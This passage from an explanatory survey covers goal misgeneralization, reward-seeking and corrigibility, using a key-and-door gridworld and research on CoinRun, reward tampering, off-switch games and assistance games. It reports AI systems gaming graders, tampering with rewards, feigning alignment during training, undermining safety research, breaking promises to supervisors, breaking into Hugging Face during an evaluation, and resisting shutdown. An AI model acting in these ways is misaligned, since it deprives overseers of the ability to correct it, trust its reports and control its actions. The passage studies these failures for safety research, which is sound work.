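The results would still need careful interpretation. An agent that had learned to go left until it hit a wall would also walk to K₃, whether or not it cared about keys. The experimenter could check this by removing the two outer keys, since only an agent with that habit would still walk to the end. Even an agent that wants reward will ignore the panel if it doesn't know what the panel does.

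An agent that stores its values in a table has no values for the new squares, so testing it there gives no clear result. The question of what an agent pursues in an unfamiliar place applies mainly to planners and to neural networks, which carry over what they learned to similar situations.

### Goals that go along with reward

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered whether training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it compares possible plans and picks the one that ranks highest by some internal objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and worried that its objective could differ from the one its designers had used to train it.

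For example, a network in the key-and-door world might rank routes by how many keys they collect before the exit. In the training building, the route that ranks highest also earns the most reward. Training would change this objective only if pursuing it lowered the agent's reward.

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied forms routes and replaces them when they fail, so a network can learn something like planning from a fixed reward. Their experiments don't show that the agent ranks its plans by an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues also described a more worrying case, in which a learned optimizer understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. A language model might know that it is in training, unlike a Sokoban agent.

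Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued more broadly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that policies will tend to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward across many tasks. They described three ways such goals could be wrong. Designers may make the same mistake in many reward functions. The agent may learn to pursue part of the feedback process, such as the score a supervisor records. Or the agent may learn to pursue something else that often accompanies reward, such as resources that many tasks require.

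In a varied set of buildings, some with spare keys and some with open doors, leaving correlates with reward more closely than collecting keys does, so consistency alone would not favour keys for long. But ease of learning also matters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. An agent meets keys earlier and more often than exits, so keys have an advantage on both counts.

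### The agent that kept collecting keys

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that was only correlated with reward in training. One of their experiments, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, closely resembles the building with three keys.

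The agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and rewards were the same in both.

In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. This delayed the remaining reward, which lowered the agent's discounted return. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys the agent was carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

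The training mazes explain why this could happen. In a training maze with, say, three keys and six chests, every key opens a chest, so picking up another key is always useful. In a maze with six keys and three chests, the fourth key is useless. The agent never saw a useless key in training, so it could learn that keys were valuable without learning that their value depended on the number of unopened chests.

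This experiment comes closest to testing whether a fixed reward can produce a lasting sub-goal. The designers gave no reward for keys, so the agent learned to pursue them because they were useful, and it continued after they stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour and report a drop in average return, but they do not report how many unnecessary keys the agent collected. The result therefore shows that such a sub-goal can persist, but not how strongly. The agent also did not learn during the test, and with further training in the new mazes it might have stopped pursuing spare keys.

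The agent also chases pictures of keys it already holds. It would have no reason to do this if its goal were to have keys. It seems to have learned the cruder goal of approaching things that look like keys.

### Coins, corners and walls

The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The same kind of failure appeared in all ten training runs.

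The agent had learned to run and jump in unfamiliar surroundings by training on a hundred thousand levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and randomizing more levels reduced the failures further.

A maze task required more varied training than CoinRun. The agent trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and in new mazes it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The difference from CoinRun makes sense, because heading for the corner still mostly works when the cheese is near it.

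The CoinRun experiments also showed that one agent can contain two different proxies. The researchers used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the value of each state. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference.

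The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an actor that followed those values would have stopped there. But the agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

A stable value for an intermediate state doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue that state, which is a problem for the convention of treating high-value states as sub-goals. In the key-and-door world, the agent acts directly on its values, so a sub-goal in the values is also a sub-goal in behaviour. In an actor-critic agent, however, the critic guides the actor during training, and the trained actor then chooses actions without using the critic's values.

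An agent running right may not be pursuing anything. To separate misdirected competence from plain failure, Langosco and colleagues compare explanations of an agent's path in which it is trying to reach some goal with explanations in which it follows a fixed rule linking what it sees to what it does. They classify a policy as goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and the goal-based explanation predicts its path better.

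They checked this definition in a 20×20 grid with two policies they wrote themselves. The probability of the goal-based explanation was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for one that wandered until it came across a memorised route. Because neither policy was learned, the test supports the definition but doesn't measure what a trained network pursues.

### How much variety is enough?

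A designer can't include every possible building in training, so it would help to know how rare the ones that distinguish the proxy from the true goal can be. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training that stops once a policy's average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a small distance ε of the best possible. They prove that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can meet this standard if the share of training levels where the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior is no larger than ε.

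Suppose one training building in a hundred has three keys and the rest have one. An agent that collects every key loses about 0.251 in return (0.729 − 0.478) in the unusual building and nothing in the others, so its average loss is about 0.0025. If training stops within 0.003 of the best return, it may produce an agent that collects every key. The theorem doesn't imply that it will, since the same training could also produce an agent that takes one key and leaves.

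Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an alternative based on regret, the difference between an agent's return and the best return available in that level. Training aims to minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the average return. A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is largest. For the key-collector, it would choose only buildings with three keys. The agent's regret would then be 0.251 every time, which is easily large enough to affect training.

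They prove in their second theorem that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of the best return in any mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. Real training methods only approximate this. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, but some of the agents still pursued the proxy.

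The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. The panel at S shows why that assumption matters. If the reward function counts pressing the panel as success, then leaving by the door has a regret of 0.271, and the adversary will keep choosing buildings with panels until the agent presses them. Training on regret can stop an agent from pursuing keys instead of reward, but it can't correct a reward that doesn't match what the designers wanted.

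### Goals left over from earlier training

Many systems train on several tasks in turn, and they may keep a goal they learned from an early task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in small mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object for three million steps, and 96 trained on one object and then another, for three million steps each.

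Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs, some of which included colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though their training had not specified how to choose between two objects. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest.

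An agent that trained on one object and then on a different one still tended to value features of the first, even when they were irrelevant to its new task. If the two objects shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Training on the same objects in the reverse order could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. These results in neural networks resemble the "finders keepers" effect that Byrnes described in a thought experiment.

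The order of training may matter for sub-goals too. An agent that first trains to find keys and then trains only on leaving might still pursue keys to some extent, even though the final stage doesn't reward finding them. The study didn't test sub-goals of this kind, since every object had itself been a rewarded goal.

It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents favoured colour over shape. After training to reach a yellow diagonal line, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. To predict such preferences, Brown and Young represent them with a few numbers and simulate how each stage of training would change them. The method fits their own agents well and extends to types of training it was not fitted to, but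 they tested it only in 8×8 mazes.

### Does reward become the goal?

Keys, coins and corners are all things in the world that correlated with reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it misunderstands what reward does to think reward itself is the most natural goal because it correlates perfectly with itself.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. In the building example, such an agent would press the panel. Turner claims that training usually won't produce an agent whose main aim is reward.

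Turner first explains that reward changes an agent by making whatever led to the reward more likely in similar situations. For example, an agent at S might start with no preference between left and right. REINFORCE, one of the standard methods he has in mind, makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. If the agent goes left and takes the shortest route out, then with a learning rate of 1, the return of 0.729 raises its probability of going left next time from 50% to about 67%. The reward determines the size of the change, but the agent doesn't need to know that rewards exist.

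Training therefore strengthens the considerations already guiding the agent. A person who enjoys a pizza was probably thinking about friends, the nearby shop and the slice in front of them, and the enjoyment makes those thoughts more likely to guide them again. Training would strengthen a desire for reward only if the agent had already acted on thoughts about reward. Turner didn't think agents would usually have such thoughts early in training.

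Many textbooks contain theorems showing when a learning agent ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the agent to keep trying everything. A person who did that would try addictive drugs and, if the theorems applied, become an addict. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, so they may never find out that pressing a panel gives them reward.

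Another objection is that training should favour agents that want reward, because it selects them for getting it. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward only at the exit, training also selects for reaching the exit. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly want other things.

The last step concerns agents that understand their own training. If an agent already cares about putting rubbish in the bin, and knows that pressing a reward button would train it to care about the button, it has a reason to leave the button alone. This is the previous section's argument for preserving goals, and it has the same weaknesses.

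Turner also thinks that, whatever agents turn out to want, designers should treat a reward function as a schedule for shaping an agent, not as a statement of how good each outcome is. This differs from a common view in the theory of Markov decision processes that the reward function represents the agent's goal.

In 2023 he added a note restricting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's action probabilities directly. He acknowledged from the start that he had not worked out what would change if the agent was a language model, and he expected some agents to have a weaker, secondary desire for reward.

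### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reward learning from human comparisons, agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he expected a capable agent to move towards pursuing reward over time. An agent that understands its situation and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that just tries to complete the task. If training favours policies that score well, it should gradually favour the agent that pursues reward.

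He also thought the comparison with people was weak. Human motives may have many sources besides learning from reward, so the fact that people want other things tells us little about what reinforcement learning does on its own.

The disagreement depends largely on whether reward ever diverges from task completion during training. Suppose 5% of the training buildings have a working panel. An agent that always leaves by the door averages 0.729. An agent that presses the panel whenever it can averages 0.95 × 0.729 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.743. This difference of 0.014 can lead training to favour the second agent. With no panels, the difference is zero and Turner's reply to the selection argument holds exactly. Christiano considered it an extremely strong assumption that the reward would perfectly match task completion.

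He is surely right that complicated tasks contain such gaps, but an agent can exploit a gap without wanting reward in general. A simple rule, "press panels", would also earn the extra 0.014. A general aim of finding out what earns reward becomes useful when there are many different gaps and no single rule covers them. The agent must also be able to work out what earns reward in unfamiliar situations. Turner similarly conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because it would be the one thing the tasks had in common.

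### Agents that take control of the signal

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a much stronger conclusion than Christiano did. They considered an advanced agent that learns what produces its reward and then plans to maximize it.

Suppose this agent has left the building many times and received a reward each time a sensor registered its exit. Its experience fits two explanations: the reward may depend on leaving or on the sensor's signal. A capable agent will think of both, and because they suggest different plans, it has reason to find out which is right. It can do so by setting off the sensor without leaving. The reward still arrives, so the agent learns that the reward depends on the signal. From then on, its best plan is to control the signal and prevent anyone from interfering with it.

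This argument applies however carefully the designers choose the reward function. The reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent can always consider acting on that process instead of doing the intended task.

Several of the argument's assumptions are open to question. The agent may have a strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended. The test may lose the agent too much reward to be worth running, or the designers may be able to keep the sensor out of reach. The agent may also try to get control and fail. Cohen and colleagues thought that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably overcome such obstacles. That is plausible for an agent far more capable than its designers, but much less so for existing agents.

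The most important assumption is that the agent plans to maximise reward. Turner criticised the paper for treating this as the point of reinforcement learning. An agent that wants to leave doesn't need to know whether the sensor or the exit produces its reward, because neither answer would change its plan. The argument therefore applies to a system designed to predict reward and choose the plan with the highest total. It doesn't show that policy-gradient training would turn a different system into this kind of planner. Byrnes's planner with edited desires is an intermediate case, since it plans for whatever it has come to want.

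### Language models that think about their graders

One of Turner's premises is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. Turner has accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers the reward signal to completing its task.

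A model hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. It might do this out of habit, because it misunderstood the task, or because it wants the score, so the many reports of reward hacking don't settle what trained models pursue. There is less evidence of models acting on the reward mechanism itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that led from simple flattery to more serious ways of gaming a reward. The models went on to alter their own reward in well under 1% of trials.

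In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a more direct measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be an evaluation, a monitor or a program that scores the model in training. In one example, a model had to produce a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

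Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to measure this, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief and watched what happened to the behaviour. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy read that graders reward a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language while the developers prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. The measure is

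grader gap = (share of compact lists when the grader prefers them) − (share when the developers prefer them)

If the first copy used compact lists 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be near 0 for a model that ignored both preferences, and negative for one that sided with the developers. It matters that the grader and the developers disagree, because a model that had only learned that compact lists were popular might also use them more.

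This is similar to a devaluation test, except that only the model's beliefs about the outcome change. A fixed habit of writing compact lists would not change with those beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed small and changed less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authorities in general.

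The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. How often the late version broke it depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's behaviour changed little. A second honesty test showed the same pattern.

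The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had taken up reward hacking less strongly. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the authority it had learned to please.

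These checks make it likely that the method measures what it should. The result for o3 is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run without the safety training that released models receive. A gap also shows only that beliefs about the grader influence the model, and they may not be its main motive.

### Reward hacking that spreads

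In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model information about reward hacking and trained it on programming tasks it could exploit. Once the model began to exploit them, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with harmful requests or undermined research on AI safety.

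A pure reward-seeker wouldn't necessarily do these things, since many of them earned no reward. The pattern fits the idea that training strengthens whatever guided the model at the time. If the model understood its exploits as cheating, training may have strengthened a general readiness to cheat.

One comparison supports this reading. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, it still learned to exploit them, but much less of the other bad behaviour followed. The tasks and rewards were the same, but being told this changed how the model could understand its own actions, which affected what it carried over to new situations. A fixed reward therefore doesn't determine what a language model learns to pursue, even when the model's behaviour in training is almost identical.

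### Do models behave differently when something grades them?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In this and similar incidents, the models seemed to be seeking reward on their current task, even by extreme means. Yet millions of people use closely related models for ordinary work every day, and those models mostly do what users ask.

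Researchers have disagreed about how to reconcile these observations. On one view, the models have learned to recognise tasks that will be graded, and they pursue the score flexibly only on those tasks. This view treats the faults that users see elsewhere, such as stock phrases or exaggerated claims of success, as more like habits. A model may agree that a user dislikes a phrase, explain why, and then use it again, which it would not do if it were pursuing the user's approval.

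Others, including researchers who study reward-seeking, reply that models also exploit loopholes fairly regularly in everyday programming, and that one person's experience is weak evidence either way. They add that much of the models' helpful behaviour probably comes from reinforcement learning with more elaborate graders. If a model can't easily guess what such a grader rewards, doing what the user asked may be its best way to score well, so a reward-seeking model could still behave well in ordinary use.

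Both sides accept that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants when they think one is present. They disagree about how much of this adaptation remains when models believe there is no grader, and existing measurements don't settle that. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what a grader prefers rather than about whether there is one.

### The answer depends on the system

The evidence suggests that networks that learn a game from images pursue correlates of reward, not reward itself. Nothing in the CoinRun or maze experiments indicates that the agents had a concept of reward to pursue, and their errors were about coins, corners and keys. More varied training can bring such an agent's behaviour into line with the intended goal, but it can't prove that the agent has that goal, because the new levels may also fail to separate the goal from some other correlate.

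When designers build a planner to predict and maximise reward, reward is its goal. Whether it would interfere with the reward signal depends on the information it has and the actions it can take. Few of the systems in these experiments are planners of this kind.

Reinforcement learning can make language models more responsive to graders, but earlier training and the way they interpret a task also shape what they do. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a reward-seeking model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. Similarly, an agent might collect a key because it likes keys or because it needs one to get out. A model that sought approval only to avoid modification should lose interest in it if it believed that a particular score would never affect its training, whereas a model that valued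 approval for its own sake should keep seeking it.

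## Specified goals, fixed rewards and learned objectives compared

When training leaves it unclear whether an agent pursues the exit, the key or the reward, designers can try stating the goal directly or building a system that learns what people want by observing them. Both methods affect what can change the objective, and therefore how long a sub-goal lasts.

### Three systems in one building

Suppose three robots are in the key-and-door world. The first plans using the goal "be at E" and a correct model of the building. The second was trained on the reward for entering E. Both fetch the key and leave. The third tries to give a person what they want, but it doesn't yet know what that is, so it begins by watching someone walk through the building.

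The person goes left once and then right three times. The third robot considers three explanations: the person wants to leave, wants to be outside with the key, or wants only to have the key. It assumes that people choose the best move nine times in ten, and choose at random if they have no preference. The probability of these four moves is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, under each of the first two explanations. Someone who wanted only the key would have no reason to go anywhere after picking it up, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 0.11. If the robot considered all three explanations equally likely at first, it now gives the first two 46% each and the third 8%.

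More demonstrations would soon rule out the third explanation, but they could never tell the first two apart, because nobody can leave this building without the key. Propping the door open would tell them apart, since a person who only wanted to leave would then walk out without the key.

| | Stated goal | Fixed reward | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the objective is | in a condition or utility function that the planner uses | in the reward program, while the agent stores the values and habits it has learned | in the system's beliefs about what a person wants |
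| What evidence can change it | none, so someone has to write a new goal | none, so designers have to change the reward and train again | the person's choices, answers and corrections |
| What happens to old sub-goals when it changes | the next plan leaves out those that no longer help | they may persist until further training changes them | they change when the system updates its beliefs and plans again |
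| Typical failure | the system meets the stated condition in an unwanted way | the agent pursues something that went along with reward, or the reward itself | the system misinterprets the person |

### Goals that designers write down

A stated goal can be more detailed than a location, such as a utility function that gives a number to each possible state or history of the world. A planner then uses its model of the world to find the action with the highest expected utility. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* contrasts this design, which it traces to Daniel Dewey's 2011 work, with reinforcement learners whose only goal is to maximise expected reward and which may therefore take control of their own reward function. A utility function can still leave out something the designers want, such as returning the key to its hook.

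Dewey also proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent gives each candidate function a probability and updates these probabilities with experience. It then chooses the action with the highest

Σ P(future | action) × Σ P(U | future) × U(future)

where the first sum is over possible futures and the second is over utility functions U. The agent judges each future by what it would believe about its objective if that future came about.

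An agent that learns its objective can have a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose a robot asks a person whether to fetch the key or leave the building, and it can affect the answer. Fetching the key would be worth 1, because the robot reaches it on the first move, while leaving would be worth only 0.729. So the robot expects to do better if it persuades the person to say "the key". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses ways to prevent this by making the expected result of learning the same whatever the agent does.

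A goal-conditioned agent learns one policy for many goals and receives the current goal as an input. Examples include the worker in a two-level agent and the robot arm that Liu and colleagues trained. Changing the input from E to K can change the agent's behaviour without further training, but its response to the input still depends on earlier training. A network trained only with the door shut may go to K first even when its goal is E and the door is open.

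A goal in a language model's prompt likewise changes the model's input but not the habits and preferences it learned in training. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested still picked up useless keys in some runs. Earlier rewards may also have made a model responsive to graders.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying goals so that an agent pursuing them will accept changes to them. In one experiment, this worked when the modified goal was in the prompt, but the paper suggests that using the modified goal in training would probably be more robust. It also warns that an agent that accepts changes could do serious damage before anyone requests a change.

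### Judging the future by the present reward

A planner can use a reward function in place of a written goal, but its behaviour then depends on which reward function it uses to evaluate future outcomes. Suppose a screen at S lets the robot spend one move rewriting its reward program so that every later step earns 1. A robot that maximises the reward signal it expects to receive predicts a return of 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, which is 9, from using the screen. Leaving would return only 0.729, so the robot uses the screen.

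Another robot could predict the same future but score it with its present reward function. Under that function, standing at S earns 0 regardless of what the altered program would pay. Even if the robot still left afterwards, using the screen would reduce its return to 0.656. Everitt and colleagues call this method current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. For a plan made at time k, the two robots maximise different sums:

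predicted signal: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

present reward function: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state at time t, Θₜ is the reward program's settings at that time, and Θₖ is its settings when the robot makes the plan.

A robot that judges plans by its present reward has no incentive to inflate the signal, but it may resist legitimate corrections. As Omohundro argued, it may protect its present reward if it expects a new one to change its later actions. The designers can avoid this by having the robot plan as though it would always follow its present reward, because blocking a change then has no expected benefit.

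Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial program rewards rocks. The program corrects itself if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change the program's settings by standing on certain squares.

| How the agent plans | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Maximises the predicted signal | changes the settings to reward both objects, then collects both |
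| Uses its present reward and anticipates later changes | avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward and ignores later changes | doesn't avoid the user or tamper with the settings, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the intended reward as unknown and trusts the user's correction | visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores later changes won't protect its reward from accidents, and it can't prepare for a correction it could have foreseen. The results also require that the reward settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. For example, if other agents could read the settings, the agent might change them to convince others that it would cooperate.

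The agent might also leave the reward program alone but give it false information, for example by triggering the exit sensor from inside. Using the present reward function doesn't prevent this if the function depends on the sensor, because a false signal still scores 1. One solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's belief about where it is, but the reward program then has to interpret that belief correctly. Like the argument by Cohen and colleagues, these results apply to agents designed to plan in a particular way, not necessarily to trained ones.

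### Learning the objective from a person

The third robot used a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify two problems with using this method alone. One is that a robot that sees someone making coffee could learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn that the person wants it. They therefore give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. This top-level objective is still hard-coded, but the robot's sub-goals depend on what it learns about the person.

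The other problem is that efficient behaviour may not be a good way to teach. In an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to teach it to the robot, which has a reason to learn it.

In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 and a paperclip is worth 0.49. If only the person's own output counted, the best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as a strong preference for staples would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that interprets this correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

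Assistance games become hard to solve when there are many possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving them and reports that it assisted effectively in a Minecraft environment with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### When uncertainty makes a robot accept correction

A robot whose only goal is to reach the exit has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether uncertainty about the objective would change this incentive. Their robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off.

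Suppose the robot can carry the key outside, switch off, or wait for the person to decide. By the robot's estimate, carrying the key outside has a 70% chance of helping, with a value of 1, and a 30% chance of locking someone in, with a value of −2. Acting is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 on average, because the robot gets the benefit when the action is good and avoids the harm when it is bad.

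Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. The robot treats being switched off as evidence that its action would have been harmful. Keeping the switch working is therefore a useful sub-goal, although nobody added a reward for doing so.

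If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, however, waiting is worth 0.7(1 − e) − 0.6e, or 0.7 − 1.3e. The robot prefers to wait if e is below about 46%. If it were 99% confident that the action was good, it would wait only if e was below about 2%. If it were certain, any chance of error would give it a reason to bypass the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly explains that deference depends on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the person's.

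A robot should not always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also warn that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies can make it less useful. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about the objective from that source and then decide whether to act.

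*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. These include the agent being able to control its own shutdown and knowing what the person has observed, and the person not requesting shutdown when continuing would be better. Having different information can therefore cause problems even when the agent and the person want the same result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this case and, according to *The Oversight Game*, finds that private information can lead an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that knows someone is trapped outside may expect an uninformed person to stop it from going to help.

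### Uncertainty within a wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic objection. The off-switch result assumes that the robot's initial beliefs and possible reward functions are correct, but people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 if a hidden preference is 0 and −50 if it is 1. The two preferences are equally likely, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, in which case the AI calculates values of 2 and 54. The AI is uncertain about the preference, but the risky action looks better than the safe one either way, so nothing the person does can persuade it to stop. The error and a preference of 1 occur together 5% of the time, which reduces the average result by 2.5, more than the largest possible gain of 2.

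Hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown command solves this version of the problem. The person can request the safe action and switch the AI off if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the faulty version of the AI will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Rewarding shutdown may also lead an AI with the correct reward function to switch itself off unnecessarily. Carey favours safeguards that depend on one small verified component instead of a completely correct model of human preferences.

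Some recent proposals don't rely on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the agent separate utilities in a strict order of priority, including one that protects a working off switch. This approach also requires designers to specify the safety objectives correctly, and researchers disagree about what those objectives should include. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops Elliott Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown might be desirable if continuing would be catastrophic.

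*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to treat human override as a setback, and conjectures that the agent will do so unless training prevents this. It accepts that the right kind of uncertainty can reverse the incentive. It also considers Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference directly. Deference learned this way might not carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is again the problem of goal misgeneralization.

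### When a reward model stops learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines value learning with a fixed reward. In a common version, the designers train a reward model on people's comparisons, freeze it, and use its scores to train a policy. The frozen model acts as a hard-coded reward for the policy, since nothing the policy learns can change how the model scores an output.

Representing uncertainty in the frozen model doesn't by itself solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once a robot can learn nothing more about the person's reward, its best policy is to maximise its average estimate of that reward. In the off-switch example, carrying the key outside would score 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for stopping, so a policy trained on those averages would carry the key outside. Asking a reliable person would be worth 0.7, but the policy can no longer benefit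 from asking, even if the system originally learned from human choices.

Freezing a reward model also preserves its errors, including any value it incorrectly scores as reward, so the policy keeps pursuing sub-goals based on the old scores until the designers update the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designers usually aim to improve performance on particular skills and don't measure how closely the reward matches specific values.

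### What behaviour can't reveal

A value learner may be unable to identify the reward even with unlimited data. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for leaving, a second gets 7, and a third gets 1 plus the earlier potential-based reward for having the key, which doesn't change optimal behaviour. All three have the same best route, so the learner can't tell from that route which reward each person gets. Someone watching a trained robot has the same problem working out whether its designers used a key bonus.

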